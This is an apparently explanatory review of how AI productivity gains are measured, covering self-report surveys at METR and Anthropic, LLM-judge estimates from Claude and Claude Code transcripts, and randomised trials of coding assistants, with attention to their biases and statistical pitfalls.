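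The 3% understates the problems in the data, because only about a third of respondents had no flags. The most common problem was shares of working time that added up to 150% or more. Someone who makes this error is unlikely to estimate an imaginary week accurately. METR also gave points to people whose estimated gain fell over time, although AI can become less useful to someone who changes jobs or projects. With only 10 removals, this could not have changed the trend much.

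METR's own staff reported lower gains in value than any other group it examined. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff know about its earlier findings on overestimated productivity and adjust their answers towards the truth. But they may adjust too far, since knowing that most people overestimate can lower someone's answer without making it more accurate. AI may also help less with their work.

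METR also closely reviewed the responses of the seven people who claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not match its sense of what AI agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The other two had given too little information to judge. METR acknowledges that its own biases could have affected these judgements. Because it reviewed only the highest answers, it also could find overstatements but not people who had underestimated their gains.

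Surveys can also test such claims by asking how much pay people would give up to keep the tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI access for a month, which is roughly consistent with a large gain. But METR considers this weak evidence. It used an AI model to estimate salaries from employers and locations, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated salary. Employees are also the wrong people to ask, because their employer receives most of the value of their extra output. METR suggests actually removing access for a month with some probability, so that respondents have a reason to answer carefully.

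### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has surveyed its employees about productivity several times, and the questions and number of respondents have varied widely. The largest published study, from December 2025, used answers collected that August from 132 engineers and researchers. On average, they said that Claude was involved in 59% of their work and made them 50% more productive. They estimated that the figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier.

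Anthropic asked respondents how Claude affected their productivity, with answer options describing how much more they got done in the same time. The options were bands of 20 percentage points up to 100%, then a single band for anything higher, which 14% of respondents chose. Someone who had become five times as productive could only choose "more than 100%", so the average depends on what number the analysts assigned to that band. There was also a single option for getting less done, however much less. In the questions about time spent on each kind of task, Anthropic included a note that less time meant "more productive".

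The 50% gain also includes work that no one would have done without Claude, which respondents put at 27% of their Claude-assisted work. If Claude was involved in 59% of all work, then about 16% of the total was new. If these averages are treated as shares of output, the 1.5 units of work that someone now completes include 0.24 units of new work and 1.26 units that somebody would have done eventually. The gain would then be 26% if the new work was worthless and 50% if it was worth as much as the rest. The answers are too coarse for a precise result, but the calculation is useful for any survey that measures gains as extra output.

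Anthropic recruited 68 of the respondents through posts on internal Slack channels and another 64 by messaging 207 people across 20 teams. The response rate to those messages was far higher than METR's, but the answers were not anonymous, and the company warned that employees may have given flattering accounts of its product. Reported time savings also varied widely. Some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude. Some of them had to clean up its code, while others persisted, with its help, on problems they would previously have abandoned, so their extra time may be a sign of better work.

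The polls in Anthropic's system cards have mostly been much smaller. The table gives their productivity estimates as factors, alongside the December study.

| Survey | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 | Productivity boost | Six estimates, from 1.15 to about 2 |
| December 2025 study | 132 | How much more they got done in the same time | Average of 1.5 |
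| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Productivity uplift | From 1.3 to 8, mean 2.52 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 130 | Uplift compared to no AI assistance | Geometric mean of about 4 |

The rise from 1.5 to 4 in eight months partly reflects better models, but the surveys are too different to show how much. Four of the seven people in the Sonnet 4.5 poll credited most of their gain to Claude Code, the company's coding tool, rather than to the improvement over the previous model. Someone who compares a new model to last month's tools will give a much lower answer than someone who compares it to having no AI. The Opus 4.6 figure is also an ordinary mean, which a few very high answers raise more than they raise a geometric mean, the kind used for Mythos Preview. Using the same kind of average for both would show a larger increase than the table suggests.

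Anthropic has also asked staff whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and their answers have influenced its safety decisions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company based its February 2026 judgement of what Opus 4.6 could do mainly on the survey of 16 staff, because most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model. In April, Anthropic asked 18 people the same question about Mythos Preview. One said the model could already replace an entry-level employee, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the software around it. The company suspected that these numbers would fall after a conversation to clarify the question, as they had for the previous model. Such conversations can correct misunderstandings, but if a company holds them only with people who give high answers,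 the corrections will mostly lower the results.

### What a fourfold gain could mean

Anthropic did not publish the wording of the question behind the fourfold figure or say how long people spent answering it. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists several things that respondents could have meant. AI might be as useful to Anthropic as having all its staff think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. It might instead be as useful as having four times as many staff, which is worth much less because many people working in parallel can't fully replace faster work. Or last week's tasks might have taken four times as long without AI, including tasks that nobody would have bothered to do without it. It also mentions the share of work done by AI, which can't be converted into any of the other measures, since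 an AI that writes 90% of the code does not make a company ten times as fast.

The choice between these meanings affects a safety judgement. One of Anthropic's risk thresholds is AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The company estimated that its measured gain produced less than a doubling, and that reaching one through staff productivity would take a gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research argues that a much smaller gain would be enough if "fourfold" means that all staff work four times as fast. In its rough model, where computing power also limits progress, a fourfold staff speedup would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and a staff speedup of a little over 5 times would double it. Redwood's own low-confidence guess for the staff speedup was only 1.55 times.

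Other evidence also suggests that 4 is too high as a measure of value. METR (2026) used Anthropic's code output to estimate its researchers' uplift. One of the more cautious versions of the calculation gave a factor between 2.33 and 2.66, and METR listed reasons why even this might be an overestimate. When Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. Staff may still have answered the question correctly, because a factor of 4 could be accurate for the tasks they now choose even if the gain in value is a factor of 2 or less.

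Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports no new productivity survey. It includes a statement from METR that answers to the earlier survey may have been overestimates, although METR had not examined that survey's methods. METR's evaluation of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, relied partly on a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with a researcher. METR (2026) refers readers to its separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which used much more internal information.

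### Minutes saved in ordinary offices

Large employers outside the AI industry usually ask how many minutes AI saves. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reports on a three-month trial in which 20,000 UK civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. Users said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, which is about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, or a speedup factor of roughly 1.06. Estimating minutes saved takes less imagination than picturing an entire month without AI, and the answers are easier to compare with a normal day. But people can still count the time saved on a draft and forget the time spent correcting it. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same assistant and found no robust evidence that time savings were raising productivity.

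Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. The records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

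These records can't show whether the 3% was accurate. A salaried employee who saves an hour a week will usually spend it on other work or a longer break, and go home at the same time. Pay rises only if the employer notices the extra output and rewards it. The reported savings could therefore be real without changing hours or wages. The study does rule out that the savings had already led to much shorter hours or higher pay. It covered the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, while half of METR's respondents in 2026 regularly used Claude Code, which can carry out long programming tasks by itself.

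### Why surveys are still useful

METR has criticised self-reports more than most organisations, but it continues to run surveys. They are cheap, they can cover many kinds of work, and a company can ask about models that outsiders cannot use. Trials may also become more expensive as AI improves, because participants have to do more extra work without it. Surveys can also ask about the value of work, which timing can't measure. METR (2026) wrote in February that it remained optimistic about questionnaires with carefully chosen questions, even though what people say about working without AI is hard to interpret.

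It is also hard to say how much surveys overestimate in general. They have tended to show larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. METR knows of only one study that collected both kinds of result from the same people on the same measure, its own trial of 16 developers. The overestimate of 40 percentage points in that trial is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't justify subtracting 40 points from every later survey.

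METR mainly proposes that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they question managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Managers already have to decide whether AI tools are worth their cost, so they may have thought harder about what the team would produce without them. They can also see when a quickly built dashboard goes unused. But managers see less of the time that staff spend checking AI output, and may want to justify purchases they approved. Redwood Research would instead question employees who understand the different meanings of uplift in detail, even though they would not be a representative sample. It would also prefer an outside organisation to run the survey.

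METR also wants to survey the same respondents again. It could then compare their median forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 with what they report that month. A match would show that they had anticipated their own later opinions, but not that either number was correct. To test the accuracy of such estimates, a company could ask managers to estimate the gain for a few specific projects, then have similar projects done without AI and record the hours.

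## Baselines estimated by AI from chat and coding transcripts

Researchers can ask an AI model, rather than the workers, how long a task would have taken without AI. The model, called an LLM judge, reads a transcript of what a person requested from a chatbot or coding agent and what the AI produced. It identifies the task and estimates how long a professional would have needed to do it without AI. The researchers then divide that estimate by the time the person spent with the AI, which they take from timestamps or another model estimate.

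The method is practical for hundreds of thousands of tasks and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But the AI making the estimate lacks information about how fast the particular user works, whether they had an old template to reuse, or whether they would have done the task at all without AI.

### Anthropic's 100,000 conversations

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) applied the method to 100,000 conversations on Anthropic's chat service. For each conversation, they asked Claude how many hours "a competent professional" with the necessary skills, tools and background information would need for the tasks the AI had done. In a separate prompt, they asked it to estimate how many minutes the user had spent, considering the number of messages, realistic typing and reading speeds, and time for reviewing the output. Claude therefore estimated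 both of the times used to calculate the time savings factor.

Some of Claude's estimates were extreme, such as years for a programming task. Tamkin and McCrory limited their influence by matching the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in each occupation, and taking the median estimate for each task. They then averaged the medians, giving more weight to common tasks. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%, a factor of 5. The savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

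The result depends heavily on how the estimates are averaged. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same prompts on a million conversations from November 2025. Its averages were 3.1 hours without AI and 15.4 minutes with it, a ratio of about 12. Both samples date from the autumn of 2025, so better models probably explain little of the difference. It more likely arises because a plain average gives full weight to very long estimates, whereas the medians limited their influence.

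A competent professional is also the wrong comparison for many users. Claude classified only 46% of the million conversations as work, with 35% personal and 19% coursework. A student might have taken much longer than a professional to write the same essay, and someone planning a holiday might have settled for a rougher plan. The baseline assumes that the professional already has all the context, which can make it too short, because an employer who hired someone would first have to explain the job.

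The transcript also omits most of what happens after the conversation. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that they could not count time spent checking Claude's work or refining it elsewhere. This time can matter a lot when the conversation is short. For example, an 80% saving on a 1.4-hour task leaves about 17 minutes with AI. If the user then spends 20 minutes checking and correcting the result, the speedup falls from a factor of 5 to 2.3.

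### Comparing Claude's estimates with recorded times

In one of two tests of the baselines, Tamkin and McCrory reworded the prompt, for example by asking about a "skilled professional" instead of an "employee with appropriate skills". Claude's estimates for the same conversations had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 across the wordings. This shows that the estimates are stable, but a consistently wrong estimator would also produce high correlations.

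The paper also compares Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects. Developers had estimated how long each task would take and then logged their hours. Claude saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code. In the table below, the rank correlation measures how well the estimates order the tasks by length, and the log correlation measures how closely they follow the recorded times on a logarithmic scale.

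| Estimator | Rank correlation | Log correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples with their true times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Tamkin and McCrory describe Claude as only slightly worse than the developers at estimating task times. That is fair for ranking the tasks by length, but less so for predicting the lengths themselves. The developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in log times and Claude's for about 21%, based on the squared log correlations. Claude may do better with a full transcript, which contains much more information than a task description.

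High correlations would not show that the baselines are the right length, because tripling every baseline would triple every time savings factor but leave both correlations unchanged. On these software tasks, Claude overestimated the time for short tasks, underestimated it for long ones, and overestimated more often overall. Tamkin and McCrory concluded that the true baselines may be slightly shorter than they reported. They did not check Claude's estimates of users' minutes against recorded times.

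### From chat tasks to the whole economy

To estimate the effect on the US economy, Tamkin and McCrory needed to know how much paid work consists of tasks that Claude speeds up. They asked Claude how many hours a week people in each occupation spend on each of their tasks, and weighted the occupations by their share of total wages. They assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. METR summarises the calculation in one line. Workers use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and these tasks become five times as fast:

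0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

METR puts the gain in labour productivity at roughly 17%. Tamkin and McCrory assumed that AI would take ten years to reach every workplace, so the gain adds about 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. That would double the average growth rate since 2019. They present the estimate as an exercise based on 2025 models and expect later models to do more.

The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, which economists use to add up productivity gains across an economy. A small gain in one activity raises total productivity in proportion to that activity's share of the economy, according to the theorem. Applying the theorem to a fivefold gain assumes that people keep spending the same share of their time on the faster tasks, as in one of Cunningham's cases.

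The logarithm limits how much errors in the baseline affect the total. If Claude's baselines were double the correct times, the true factor would be 2.5 and the yearly gain 1.0 points instead of 1.8. If they were half the correct times, the factor would be 10 and the gain 2.5 points.

The choice of which tasks to count matters more. The larger sample of a million conversations contains many rare tasks. Appel and colleagues got 1.8 points again when they counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations, but about 5 points when they lowered the cut-off to 15. They chose the higher cut-off because it reproduced the earlier result, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation. However, the higher cut-off is close to the first study's minimum as a share of the sample.

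The estimates of weekly hours are also uncertain. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, point out that Tamkin and McCrory checked these only for consistency between prompts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead combined survey data on how often workers do each task with a language model's judgement of which tasks take longer. Weighting tasks by time can change the estimated share of an occupation's work that language models could help with. For massage therapists, an earlier weighting that ignored time put this share at 44% of tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks, such as keeping treatment records, take up only 16% of working time.

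METR's main objection is that a fivefold time saving on the requests people bring to Claude may not apply to all the work in the same category. For example, one category in the database covers translating written material, including legal documents, scientific works and news reports. Claude may translate a simple paragraph five times as fast as a person but save little time on a contract that a translator has to check line by line. People may also translate more simple paragraphs because it has become easy. Their total translation time could then stay the same, and the saving estimated from conversations would be large even if the value of their work hardly rose. If the fivefold saving applied to only half the work in each category, the economy-wide gain would be about 0.9 points a year.

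Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, replies that the categories are already narrow. It argues that chatbots can do translation and memo writing from start to finish, so there may be little reason to divide these tasks further. This is reasonable for routine documents, but translation clearly includes both easy and difficult work. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how translators divided their hours between easy and difficult work before they had AI.

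Appel and colleagues later adjusted the estimate to account for tasks at which Claude fails. They had Claude classify each conversation as successful or not, then multiplied the log saving on each task by its success rate. Claude classified 67% of the chat conversations as successful, and the estimated yearly gain fell from 1.8 points to 1.2. For requests that businesses sent through their own software, the success rate was 49% and the estimated gain fell to 1.0.

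This adjustment still understates the effect of failure, because it assumes that a failed attempt saves no time, when it actually adds time. Suppose a task takes 84 minutes by hand and 17 with Claude, and a third of attempts fail completely and have to be redone by hand. The average time is then about 45 minutes, a speedup factor of 1.9. Using that factor for all the tasks gives a gain of about 0.7 points a year. The true gain is probably between the two estimates, since a failed draft often contains something useful.

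Appel and colleagues also considered bottlenecks, the parts of a job that AI does not speed up but that still have to be done. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends the same hours in the classroom. When they assumed that workers could not easily substitute one task for another, the gain fell to 0.7 to 0.9 points, or 0.6 to 0.8 with the adjustment for failures. When they assumed that workers could easily shift towards the faster tasks, it rose to 2.2 to 2.6 points without that adjustment.

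### METR's study of coding transcripts

In February 2026, METR published a smaller study with better evidence of how long people had spent with the AI. It covered 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January.

METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person had typed at least one message. It counted each window only once, even if the person was directing several agents. This is a rough measure of active time. An engineer who types at 9:01 and 9:29 and reads the agent's code in between is counted as working for 20 minutes instead of 28, while one who types a single line and then leaves for lunch is counted as working for ten minutes.

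For the baseline, GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful output. METR told it to exclude:

- work that the user rejected or abandoned
- setting up and managing the agents
- explaining code that the agent had written in the same session
- fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced
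- writing up long plans, beyond the time needed to reach the design

These rules are stricter than Anthropic's prompt, which covered all the tasks the AI had done. Failed requests lower METR's factor because the time someone spends on them counts as time with AI but adds nothing to the baseline. But the judge can miss failures, because it was instructed to assume success when a user changed the subject without complaining.

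METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated another eight from the resulting code changes and task descriptions. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and the log correlation was 0.83.

That is higher than the 0.67 for developers in Anthropic's test, but Anthropic compared the developers' estimates with logged hours, while METR compared its judge's estimates with its staff's estimates, which may have been wrong. If METR's staff were as accurate as those developers, and the judge had no information about the true times beyond what the staff's estimates reflected, the judge's correlation with the true times would be only about 0.56.

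The table shows the results for each person.

| Staff member | Main agents running at once, on average | Hours a day with Claude Code | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.5 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.4 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Allowing for day-to-day variation, METR put the range of factors at about 1.5 to 13. People who ran more agents at once tended to have higher factors. Staff member A often had more than ten terminal sessions open, and wrote detailed plans so that some agents could work alone for one to three hours or longer. METR thinks working this way may substantially raise the factor, but seven people are too few to show cause and effect.

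A's figures also show why the factor can't measure value. Multiplying 11.3 hours by 11.6 gives about 130 hours of unassisted work a day, which would take 16 engineers working eight hours each. METR would be very unlikely to have hired 16 engineers to do the same things. In A's most extreme session, which had a factor of 196, A used two messages to have an agent evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. The judge estimated that this would take 785 minutes without AI, but an engineer working by hand would probably have looked at a few of the tools and chosen one.

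### Why METR calls the factor a soft upper bound

METR believes each person's time savings factor is higher than their actual gain in productivity, partly because of this kind of task substitution. The staff member said that 3.5 of the eight sampled code changes would not have happened without AI. Those changes made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If they were worth nothing, the gain in value from the sample would be about half of what the time savings factor suggests.

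The judge also gave longer times than the humans did for most of the 34 transcripts. METR suggests several reasons. Staff usually work on what they know best, so they are faster than a typical experienced engineer. The judge reads each transcript separately, so it can count work that the user undid or repeated in a later session. It also tends to count a task as successful when the user quits without reporting a problem.

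METR asked several staff members to estimate their own speedup factor for a few days of work with Claude Code. All their estimates were below the judge's, and most were below the 90% confidence interval. If the staff overestimated their speedup, as the developers in METR's earlier trial did, the judge's estimates were too high by even more than this comparison suggests.

People also do some of their work without Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings with a factor of 1. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of 8, so the overall factor is 2.5.

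The bound is "soft" because some errors could go the other way. Suppose the researcher spends only two hours in meetings, and uses a chatbot for the other two on research that would have taken ten times as long. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 16 + 20 + 2 = 38 hours, an overall factor of 4.75, higher than the factor for coding alone. METR considers this unlikely for the staff in its study.

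### Whether AI judges estimate too high or too low

A later study, Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), found the opposite error. It describes an AI judge that estimates how long the work done in sessions with Devin, the coding agent Cognition sells, would have taken without it. Cognition asked 126 users for their own estimates for 258 completed sessions. It used 25 of the sessions to develop the judge and the other 233 to test it. The judge's estimates had a log correlation of 0.74 with the users' estimates, and about half were within a factor of two of them.

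Before calibration, Cognition's judge consistently gave shorter times than the users, so the company roughly doubled the judge's estimates. One reason for the gap may be that Cognition told the judge to leave out any work the user had already done, such as diagnosing a bug, and to assume an engineer with the right expertise. The users may also have exaggerated, since they knew they were talking to the company that makes Devin. If so, calibrating the judge to their answers built the exaggeration into every later estimate. METR's and Cognition's results together don't provide a general correction for LLM judges, because the error depends on the instructions and on whose estimates count as correct.

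Cognition expects errors on single sessions to cancel out over many sessions, which works for random errors but not for a bias that all the estimates share. Even after calibration, the users' total was 1.4 times the judge's, because an underestimate by a given factor is off by more hours than an overestimate by the same factor. If the judge estimates two hours and the truth is equally likely to be one hour or four, the average true time is 2.5 hours. Cognition deliberately reports the judge's lower total to be conservative.

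Different models also give different time estimates, even when they rank tasks in the same order. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI adapted METR's method to estimate the human time behind 7,524 code changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose estimates had log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with one another. But for the median code change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. A study that used only one of these models could have reported a much larger or smaller time saving from the same code.

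Epoch AI took the middle estimate for each change and added up the hours for 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days contained more than 24 hours of estimated unassisted work, up from 2% a year earlier. The increase is better evidence than the 8% figure, as long as the judges' errors did not change over time, because the figure depends heavily on the judges' scale. In the 2026 data, 25% of days had at least 12 estimated hours, so the share would be 25% instead of 8% if all the estimates were half as long as they should be. Epoch AI calls its results an upper bound on time saved because of task substitution.

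### Testing the method against a trial

Human estimates may become less useful for checking LLM judges as AI agents take on longer work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, warns that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the correct answer. It values the work by comparing it with the prices of freelance jobs, and finds that the estimated value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. It uses these prices for comparisons over time, not as literal dollar values.

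*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates human time without asking a model for it. It infers how difficult tasks are from which AI models succeed at them, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into minutes. On those tasks, difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in log human time. But the method needs many models to attempt the same task, with a reliable test of success, and a transcript records only one attempt. It could also underestimate human time for work that is slow for people but easy for AI, such as reading hundreds of documents.

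The most informative test would be to run a judge on the tasks from a randomised trial, which METR suggests as further work. Researchers could then compare the judge's baselines with the control group's recorded hours, and the speedup factor it estimates from transcripts with the speedup the trial measured. Cognition's later validation used users' estimates instead of recorded hours, and Epoch AI had no true times to compare with.

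People working without AI leave no chat transcript, so for such a test researchers would have to give the judge the finished work from both groups, without indicating who had used AI. If tasks are assigned at random and both groups' work is equally complete, the judge should give them about the same baseline. If it gives the AI group longer times, researchers could check whether that group had produced more or the judge had counted longer code as more work.

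## Randomised trials that compare work with and without AI

Researchers who run a randomised trial measure the baseline by recording how long the control group takes. An early trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot shows how far a guess can be from the recorded time. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) advertised for freelance programmers to write a simple web server, and gave a maximum expected time of about an hour. The control group took 161 minutes on average, and the group with Copilot took 71. Copilot therefore made people 2.26 times as fast, but with the advertised hour as the baseline the factor would be 0.84, which would suggest that Copilot slowed them down.

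Researchers running a randomised trial still have to decide which tasks to time, whom to recruit, what to count as output, and whether to randomise people or tasks. In trials of coding tools between 2022 and 2025, participants took anywhere from 56% less time to 19% more with AI than without it, and these choices probably explain much of that range.

### Assigning people or assigning tasks

In trials that randomly assign people, each participant works either with AI or without it throughout. The main difficulty is that people differ greatly in speed. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave the same programming task to 96 Google engineers, who spent between 4 and 271 minutes on it. With that much variation, a trial of 96 people would fail more than half the time to detect a true time saving of 20%. Halving the margin of error requires four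 times as many people.

When researchers assign tasks, the same person does some with AI and others without it, so differences between people largely cancel out. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a two-day variant with a company's robot programmers. On the first day, one group worked without AI in the morning and with an AI agent in the afternoon, while the other group did the reverse, so that tiredness would not favour either side. Each engineer attempted every type of task once with the agent and once without, but never repeated a task. Engineers had to move on when they reached a task's time limit. This can distort a baseline, because an unfinished task is counted as taking no longer than its limit.

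Randomising tasks rather than people also has drawbacks. What a person learns from AI on one task may speed up a later task done without it. The researchers also have to fix the tasks in advance, so they can't see task substitution. Assigning people for weeks or months can reveal it, along with side effects on other work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a 17-day trial at Alibaba in August 2024 that assigned 302 customer service workers to use an AI agent and 345 to work without it. The two groups handled about 680,000 chats. The workers with AI supervised the agent on the chats it could handle and answered the others themselves. If supervising the agent distracted them from their other customers, comparing whole workdays would capture the effect, but timing only the agent's chats would miss it.

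### Early trials with a single task

Peng and colleagues ran their trial in May and June 2022 with 95 freelancers, most of them from India and Pakistan. They paid the freelancers between $20 and $160, depending on speed. The clock started when a participant opened a copy of the project and stopped at the first version that passed all twelve automatic tests. The control group could use internet search and programming forums but not Copilot.

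The time saving was 56%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 89%, which corresponds to a speedup factor between 1.3 and 9. The average times cover only those who finished, about 35 people in each group. They are elapsed times, so any breaks would have counted as work. Four people, all in the control group, took more than five hours, but the result held up when the researchers excluded them.

Paradis and colleagues chose a task closer to ordinary work at a large company. In the summer of 2024, participants started from ten files of unfamiliar code and used Google's internal tools to add a service that logged messages. Engineers with three AI features, such as code completion, took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the control group. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, the study estimated that those with AI took 21% less time, a speedup factor of 1.27. The interval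 ran from 40% less time to 3% more.

Adjusting for the engineers' coding hours and seniority mattered because, by chance, 44% of the AI group normally coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the control group, and engineers who coded that much did the task about a third faster. Without this adjustment, the estimated time saving was 26%.

Paradis and colleagues think their estimate is lower than the one for Copilot mainly because they recruited full-time Google engineers instead of freelancers. The tasks also differed. Participants in the Copilot trial wrote a basic web server, which Becker and colleagues at METR point out is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the code that AI models learn from. Short, self-contained tasks with automatic tests are easy to time, but AI also tends to do well on them.

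### Counting completed work instead

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three trials of Copilot that companies ran during normal work in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft assigned access to some developers individually and to others by team, the consultancy Accenture assigned it individually, and a large electronics manufacturer gave it to teams on different dates. The researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week, rather than timing tasks.

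Many developers who could use Copilot did not. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails months later raised the share to 42.5%. The researchers therefore scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the gain for people who started using Copilot because they had access. For example, if half of a group uses a tool and the whole group completes 5% more work, the users' estimated gain is 10%, and the random error in the estimate doubles too.

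The table shows these estimates alongside those from a simpler method, which ignores random assignment and compares how output changed for developers who had adopted Copilot and for those who had not.

| Company | Gain in pull requests, using random assignment (standard error) | Gain from comparing adopters with others |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% (13) | 8% |
| Accenture | 18% (19) | 53% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 54% (43) | 2% |
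| Combined | 26% (10) | 6% |

The combined gain of 26% has a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The simpler method gave a much lower figure at Microsoft and a much higher one at Accenture. Some of these differences may be chance, but they suggest that selection effects can distort results in either direction. Accenture also abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. A rough estimate from that trial was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points, and including the trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

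The findings of 56% less time and 26% more pull requests can both be true, because the trial with a single task measures the effect on one kind of coding, whereas the company trials measure the effect on a developer's whole week. Suppose a developer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on the kind of coding that Copilot speeds up, and Copilot cuts that time by 56%. The same week's work now takes 34.4 hours. If she fills the remaining time with more of the same mix of work, her output rises by 16%.

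Developers can also open more pull requests without doing more work. If developers with AI make each one a fifth smaller, 26% more pull requests contain almost exactly the same amount of work. Becker and colleagues raise this objection to the company trials. Cui and colleagues reply that a company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. They also looked at quality and found that at Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the code after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture, a smaller share of attempts to compile the code succeeded.

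Trials outside software had also found gains by then. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, whose productivity rose by 12% to 25% on 18 tasks designed to resemble their daily work.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues timed real work instead of counting pull requests. Their 16 developers worked on open-source projects that averaged over a million lines of code, and had contributed to them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour whether or not they used AI, because paying per task might have led them to split up their work or lower their standards.

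Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, preferably taking no more than two hours each, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided whether AI was allowed on each task, nearly always by a simulated coin flip. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers chose the order of the tasks and submitted the code to their project's usual review. They then reported how long they had worked on each task, including any changes after the review.

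They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. To compare them, Becker and colleagues used a regression on the logarithm of time:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε covers everything else that made a task quicker or slower. The effect of AI on time is exp(β) − 1. Including the forecast adjusts for each task's difficulty, which reduces the random error. It also corrects for a chance difference between the groups, since developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI for the tasks assigned to the AI group and 106 for the others.

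Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval of about 2% to 39%, which corresponds to a speedup factor between 0.72 and 0.98. The developers reported their own times and recorded their screens, so the researchers could check the reported times for bias. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% measured by recording length and 24% measured by reported time.

### What the developers believed

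Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists to predict the result. They offered them money for accurate answers.

| Source | Effect of AI on time | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Machine learning specialists' forecast | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less | 1.25 |
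| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 |

The developers' later estimate implies a baseline that was, on average, about 50% longer than the one the trial measured, even though they had spent weeks alternating between working with and without AI. For example, if a task took 119 minutes with AI, someone who believes that AI cut the time by 20% must think the task would have taken 149 minutes without it, but the trial's results suggest 100.

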